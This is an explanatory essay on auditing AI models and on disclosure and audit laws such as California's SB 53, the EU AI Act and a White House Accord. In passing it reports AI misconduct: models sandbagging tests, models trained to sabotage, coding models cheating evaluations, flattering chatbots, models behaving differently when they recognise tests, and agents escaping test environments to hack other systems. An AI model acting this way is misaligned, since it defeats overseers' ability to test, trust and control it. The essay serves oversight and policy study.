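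Auditors can fail even with extensive access to a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. They had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity, but classified only one of five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. The opposing team had made some harmless models look suspicious on purpose, so this was a harder test than most audits.

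An audit at Anthropic in January 2026 was much easier. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, did not know which were which. He read test conversations that an AI agent had generated and sorted all five correctly within two hours.

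The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging the scores across thousands of conversations obscured those examples. A published audit that gave only average scores could obscure the same kind of evidence.

### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits need more than the ability to query a model. It calls for white-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it, and for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

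The main problem with auditing a model only by querying it is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so she may miss a rare failure. A developer that knows her questions can also prepare for them. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

Auditors who can only query a product also can't tell which part of it produced a result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that doesn't answer a question. A filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the reply.

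Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with the example of a chatbot that panders to users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Queries can prove that a chatbot panders, but not that it never does. If software couldn't tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. But few modern chatbots would pass this test, because one that keeps track of what users say about themselves probably represents their politics somewhere, whether or not it panders.

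*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) supports Casper and colleagues with a test of lie detectors for language models. It scored each detector by how often it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. A detector with access to one layer of the model's internal activity scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, while one without that access scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. Full access added 0.21 to the score for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for a Gemma model, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

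The best evidence that auditors can find flaws without a model's weights comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. One model, for example, treated old age as protecting against death. GPT-6 Astra, which could only send in patient data and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Access to the weights added little where the researchers tried it. Their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that the maker of a medical model could permit such an audit without disclosing the weights.

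A stroke model is much easier to audit than a chatbot because it takes 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and an auditor can vary each one. Astra's instructions also listed the three kinds of problem to look for. Astra reported about ten problems for each flawed model, though it nearly always listed the planted one first. Of the reported problems that the researchers could check, 60 percent failed their test, mostly because the problem was real but small.

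*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum that an audit needs, because queries produce evidence about how a system behaves in practice. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep querying the public product even after they get the weights. An auditor who examined only the weights of GPT-4o would miss any fault in its memory feature or system prompt.

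### Finding a problem and finding its cause

Ordinary use has exposed several serious problems in chatbots, but finding the cause usually took more.

| Problem | What people learned by using the chatbot | Where the explanation came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | It praised almost any idea | OpenAI's account of its training |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | It praised Hitler | xAI's account, which outsiders can't check |
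| Grok 4's answers on Israel, July 2025 | It searched for Elon Musk's posts first | Willison's tests and the system prompt, later confirmed by xAI |
| Meta's sexual role-play with minors, 2025 | It took part | Partly from the leaked standards |
| Claude's lower quality, August–September 2025 | Its answers got worse | Anthropic's investigation of its own servers |

Outsiders found the cause on their own in only one of the five cases, Grok 4's searches, where they had the prompt as well as the answers. In the other four, the decisive information came from inside the company.

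Casper and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about explaining problems than about detecting them. But the table includes only problems that people noticed, and a public chatbot could have a loyalty as narrow as the one Lamerton and Roger planted without anyone noticing.

### Planted and natural behaviors

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of it in ways researchers can often read, while a habit that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviors also help with natural ones. But a behavior planted by a team trying to fool auditors may be harder to find than one that arose by accident.

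Some planted behaviors also barely appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behavior. The paper's method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

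The results of automated audits can also change with small details of the setup. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how much coding models cheat, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing agent could read the model's answers to an earlier test. A short summary of that test, without the answers, produced most of the increase. In another case, giving the agent real code to work from lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Two auditors could therefore publish very different scores for the same model, and readers couldn't compare them without knowing the full setup of each audit.

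Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, and their average realism score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Companies would help outsiders build more realistic tests by publishing their prompts and tool descriptions.

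The human audits were small, with four teams in one case, one team in another and a single auditor in the third. Anthropic's staff helped run all three, which means much of what the public knows about auditing AI models comes from a company that auditors would examine.

### Rules that restrict testing

Even outsiders who need only black-box access may not be free to use it. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has to ask for such advice, which may break the rules. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues report that these risks push researchers toward safer subjects and make some reluctant to publish.

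They proposed two protections, together called a safe harbor. Under the legal protection, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical protection, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

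Companies could reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofit organizations vouch for researchers, or giving researchers a clear way to appeal a suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would protect only researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could make these promises on their websites without waiting for a law.

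Some developers run programs that give selected researchers access. These can be useful, but the company chooses who gets in, and Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get in. Meta's election study had a similar weakness because Meta helped set its agenda.

Progress on legal protection has been slow. HackerOne, which connects companies with people who find security flaws, introduced a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research in January 2026, as Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That August, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI. None contained a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work.

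Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) point out that many flaws go unreported or are reported to only one of the developers they affect. They propose a standard report form and a central office that would pass each report to every affected developer.

### Examining weights and data without releasing them

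Developers have good reasons not to hand over weights or training data. A leak could benefit competitors, and criminals could retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risk.

One option is a special API that lets auditors run their tools on the company's servers without copying the weights. The company could also give them a mock model and dataset for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. The API is hard to design because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request.

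Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company's offices. They would have more freedom there than through an API, but travel and staff time would make it expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Contracts and professional rules can reduce the risk further. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records, and they face penalties for leaking or trading on them. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make AI auditors no riskier than a developer's own employees, who often move to competitors.

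Working inside a company can make auditors less independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses replacing them regularly, but new auditors have to learn the company's systems from scratch. It recommends settling in advance what auditors may access and how they may report their findings, and protecting them from lawsuits over agreed tests. Otherwise they might soften their conclusions to avoid legal trouble.

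For now, companies largely decide how much access to give. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that only some companies let outsiders test models before release, and that companies often described their own tests too briefly for anyone to repeat them. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, readers who see "we found no hidden objective" can't tell whether the auditors searched the training data or only prompted the chatbot.

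## Disclosure and audit laws for AI developers

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish and how much to show auditors. Several governments began to limit that freedom in 2025 and 2026. Most of the new laws concern two documents, the safety framework and the model report. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A model report accompanies a particular model and summarizes the developer's test results for those risks.

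### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Who discloses | What, and to whom | Who checks, and with what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public; serious incidents to the state | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
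| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks to the public; serious incidents to the state | The state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety frameworks, model reports and audit results | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
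| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Training data summaries to the public; safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office | The European Commission, which can test models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
| US federal purchasing rules | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Documents about the model, to the agency | The agency, which can end the contract |
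| The White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Their internal controls, to outside auditors | Auditors whom the companies hire; the Accord is voluntary |

For large developers, the EU's maximum penalties are far larger than California's. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission has been able to impose the AI Act's fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, since August 2. For one violation, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in the EU but at most $1 million in California. The California fine would be 0.002 percent of its revenue, which a company could treat as an operating expense.

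Few of these rules cover the disclosures that would help someone explain a chatbot's everyday behavior. The next table shows which rules require developers to disclose system prompts, training data summaries, feedback guidelines or change logs.

| Rule | Which of the four it requires | Does it concern only severe risks? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act | None | Yes |
| SB 315 | None, though a modified model needs its own report | Yes |
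| AI Act and code of practice | A public training data summary; under the code, the system prompt, to the AI Office only | No, but the code's safety chapter does |
| Federal purchasing rules | None in particular; a seller can choose to provide its system prompt | No |
| White House Accord | None so far | This depends on standards due in January 2027 |

California requires training data summaries too, under a separate law, AB 2013. No rule in the table requires developers to publish their feedback guidelines or a change log. If OpenAI released another update like the one in April 2025 that made its model flatter users, the state laws would require at most a new model report on catastrophic risks, which would not have to cover flattery.

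The federal purchasing rules come closest to covering models' ordinary behavior. A July 2025 executive order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A company can meet part of this requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. But these disclosures go to the agency rather than the public, and a company can provide other documents instead of its system prompt.

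### What European regulators receive

In Europe, regulators see much more than the public does. The code of practice, written by thirteen independent experts, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing these documents.

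Wan and colleagues found that, by late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in their index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed. These five must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show that they do in another way.

The code may already have changed what companies write. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk developers should assess, and Google's next safety framework included it. This is slight evidence that an outside standard can broaden a company's disclosures, though it doesn't show that Google's models became less manipulative.

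The AI Office could use its documents to make checks that outsiders can't, such as comparing the system prompt that OpenAI files with the one ChatGPT is running. It began asking developers for information in August. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing, so the first big case may be decided on what the Act covers before anyone examines what the companies disclosed.

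### How SB 53 works

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the Californian law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, they must publish a report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, and describes the role of any outside evaluators. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework every year. They can redact parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

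"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It covers a model that could contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to a billion dollars in damage. It also covers a model that escapes its developer's control, commits crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or gives expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

SB 53 is milder than its supporters first wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits and a way to shut models down. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the group recommended outside risk assessments and disclosure of how developers obtain training data. A draft of SB 53 included outside assessments,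 according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* points out that the final law has no audit requirement and no provision on where training data comes from.

A developer that lies in these documents takes a risk, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks. Insiders are the people most likely to know that the public version is false, as with Meta's leaked chatbot standards.

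Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. Whether an incident like the 2026 hacks counts as a critical safety incident in California depends partly on how much harm it caused and on whether the model deliberately evaded its safeguards. The company decides this first, much as employers in New York City decide whether their hiring software falls under the city's law. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would rarely know about one inside a company's test environment.

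The public will learn little from the official figures on incidents. The law firm ZwillGen says the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report from January 2027, with anonymous, combined information. Readers could learn that developers reported, say, 12 incidents, but not which companies they happened at. They also couldn't tell whether a rise from 12 to 20 meant that models had become more dangerous or that companies had started reporting more. Removal counts in platform transparency reports have the same weakness.

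### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without special safeguards. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's framework requires these safeguards for such models.

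OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should then have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

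The dispute is good evidence that a published framework can be useful. Outsiders could compare a specific written promise with what OpenAI said about the model, without access to the model's weights. But they could not settle the disagreement. To do that, someone with authority has to decide what the promise meant, and someone with access to the model has to check how long it can work without supervision.

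The accusation against OpenAI also shows that developers have an incentive to keep their promises vague. OpenAI was open to the accusation because it had promised something fairly definite. A company that promised only to "apply appropriate safeguards" would have been almost impossible to accuse, and SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer must promise in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a developer could comply while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers because it considers them unimportant. A developer that regretted making a stricter promise could drop it by publishing a new framework.

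Publicity may discourage the most blatant versions of this, because business customers, employees and journalists read the frameworks and would probably criticize a company that published an empty one. But a gradual shift to vaguer wording would be much harder to notice unless readers compared each version with the last, as Willison does for Anthropic's system prompts.

### What model reports left out before the law

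Wan and colleagues examined the main models of 13 developers in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Their counts are a useful baseline for judging model reports.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests that it ran before release | 4 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
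| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How much the test questions overlapped with the training data | 0 |

Companies have a reason to publish the results in the first row, because good scores help sell models. Results of risk tests are more likely to attract lawsuits. SB 53 should raise the figures in the third row, since it requires developers to summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. It does not require them to publish the test code and prompts, so a reader may learn that a model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge but be unable to repeat the test.

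The last row matters for every test result because a model that saw the questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. If a company doesn't disclose the overlap between its training data and the test, a reader can't tell a capable model from one that has memorized the answers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The table comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic attempt to measure what AI developers disclose. The index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps run, gives each company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest.

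Part of the sharp rise and later fall in scores on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index came from changes in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators per company. In 2025 only 30 percent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74 percent, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six companies they scored, which averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that submitted reports.

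The set of companies in the index changed as well. Four of the 13 companies scored in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new, and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, so most of the 17-point drop came from the change in companies. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

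The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers revised the rest. They made several stricter because companies had been earning points for useless answers. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A 2025 point therefore requires more disclosure than a 2024 point, which makes the two averages hard to compare.

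Some companies, however, disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. These comparisons are more convincing than the averages because each one follows the same company on the same question.

The index has a rough equivalent for each of the four disclosures that matter most for diagnosis. For two of them, scores on groups of indicators give only a minimum number of companies.

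| Disclosure | Closest indicator | Companies with the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The default prompt for at least one product or service | At least 3: AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM |
| Training data summary | The size of the training data | 5: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer |
| Feedback guidelines | Instructions to the people who produce training data | At least 1: IBM |
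| Change log | A public change log | 13 |

Every company got the point for a change log, including OpenAI, whose entries at the time often left out which component had changed. A company could get the point just by having a log, even if no one could use it to explain a change in behavior.

A company can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't know how its data workers are paid or protected. This is honest, but readers still don't learn how those workers are treated. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing a system prompt earns as many points as disclosing how much water the company used in training. The researchers score what companies state, which they usually can't check against internal records.

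The scorers were fairly strict about answers that might be out of date. Anthropic had described its instructions to raters in earlier research papers, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave it no point because readers couldn't tell whether the company still used them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no point for explaining how it acquires data when it listed public information, material from partners, and data from users and trainers. The statement OpenAI posted for AB 2013 is about as general.

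Companies increasingly explain their silence. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, including that details about training data could help people poison it. That is a reasonable concern about some details. But IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, so a company can evidently answer most of these questions and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand this information before they buy, and it faces less pressure than OpenAI or Google to protect the design of a leading model. (Stanford has research partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scores.)

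### Applying the platform record to AI audits

The new audit rules for AI developers could repeat the weaknesses of the platform audits. The six companies in the White House Accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors must check.

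Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to arrange an independent audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that the law also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. The first audits are not due until 2028.

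Under the Accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as platforms do under the DSA. A company could therefore replace a critical auditor, as X did, and avoid addressing the criticism unless the standards require each new auditor to follow up on the previous one's findings.

California is regulating the auditors first. AB 1405, passed in 2026, creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors. A registry can keep out frauds, but the accounting firms that audited the platforms all had strong formal qualifications. The state could learn more about applicants by having them audit models with planted faults, as researchers have done in blind audits, and register only those who find a reasonable share of the faults.

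The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on these laws, expects reputation to keep auditors honest. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving the books. PwC, which gave Facebook's privacy program a clean assessment covering the period of the Cambridge Analytica affair, is still one of the world's largest accounting firms.

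SB 315 centers on the safety framework that each developer writes for itself. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. EY was in a similar position when it judged Facebook partly by Facebook's own definitions. The main general US standard for managing AI risks, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and Illinois may be able to borrow from those standards by 2028.

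The Accord's focus on internal controls is concerning for the same reason. An auditor could approve the controls and miss the main danger, as PwC did at Facebook. The auditor could confirm that a safety team meets every week and signs off on each model, but never test whether any model is safe.

DSA auditors often gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. If the Commission opens its cases against Anthropic and OpenAI, auditors working under the Accord will have the same excuse within weeks of being hired. The companies' handling of AI agents, which most needs an independent check, could then go unexamined. A standard could prevent this by requiring auditors to report their findings and note any open investigation.

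The Accord's two deadlines cover hiring auditors and setting standards, but not publishing anything. An unpublished audit could still lead a company to fix a fault, but outsiders would not know whether it had. Earlier promises to the White House are a poor precedent. Wan and colleagues cite research on 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were protecting the weights.

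Congress could replace some of this with a binding rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supports this provision, the first time it has backed a federal audit requirement.

### Whether disclosure should come first

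*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argues for starting with disclosure because governments face risks whether they act or wait. If they act before they understand AI's risks, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, a serious accident may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

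The platform audits support part of this argument. The DSA required audits from the start, before anyone had agreed how to measure a platform's effect on civic discourse, so many auditors checked paperwork or declined to judge. Requiring audits of AI models in 2023 might have had much the same result. SB 53 has also quickly influenced other states. New York and Illinois have both adopted similar frameworks.

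Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so it will probably catch only flagrant violations. The group also points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already in use. It concludes that the law is a good first step but would be a poor model for the whole country. Stanford Law School's analysis similarly says the law produces only "disclosure of intentions".

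Both sides can cite the same authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the experts whom Newsom consulted, outlined the idea of "trust but verify". It also warned that transparency alone is not enough, because tobacco companies had managed to mislead the public about evidence that already existed. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.)

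The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, and on that the critics have the better argument. Evidence from disclosure is useful to future lawmakers only if it is accurate, and companies are least likely to volunteer the evidence that would justify stricter rules. According to the Commission, Meta reported the risk of scam ads in four annual assessments while the risk stayed largely the same. By testing the ads, regulators could have learned nearly everything they would have learned from four more years of such reports.

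Some checks don't need a mature auditing profession. A state official could choose one claim from each model report, such as the result of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and ask the developer for the records behind it. This would be cheap, and because developers wouldn't know which claim the official would pick, they would have a reason to make all of them accurate. Illinois has at least set a date for its first audits. In California, developers must already publish their claims, but SB 53 sets no deadline for verifying them.
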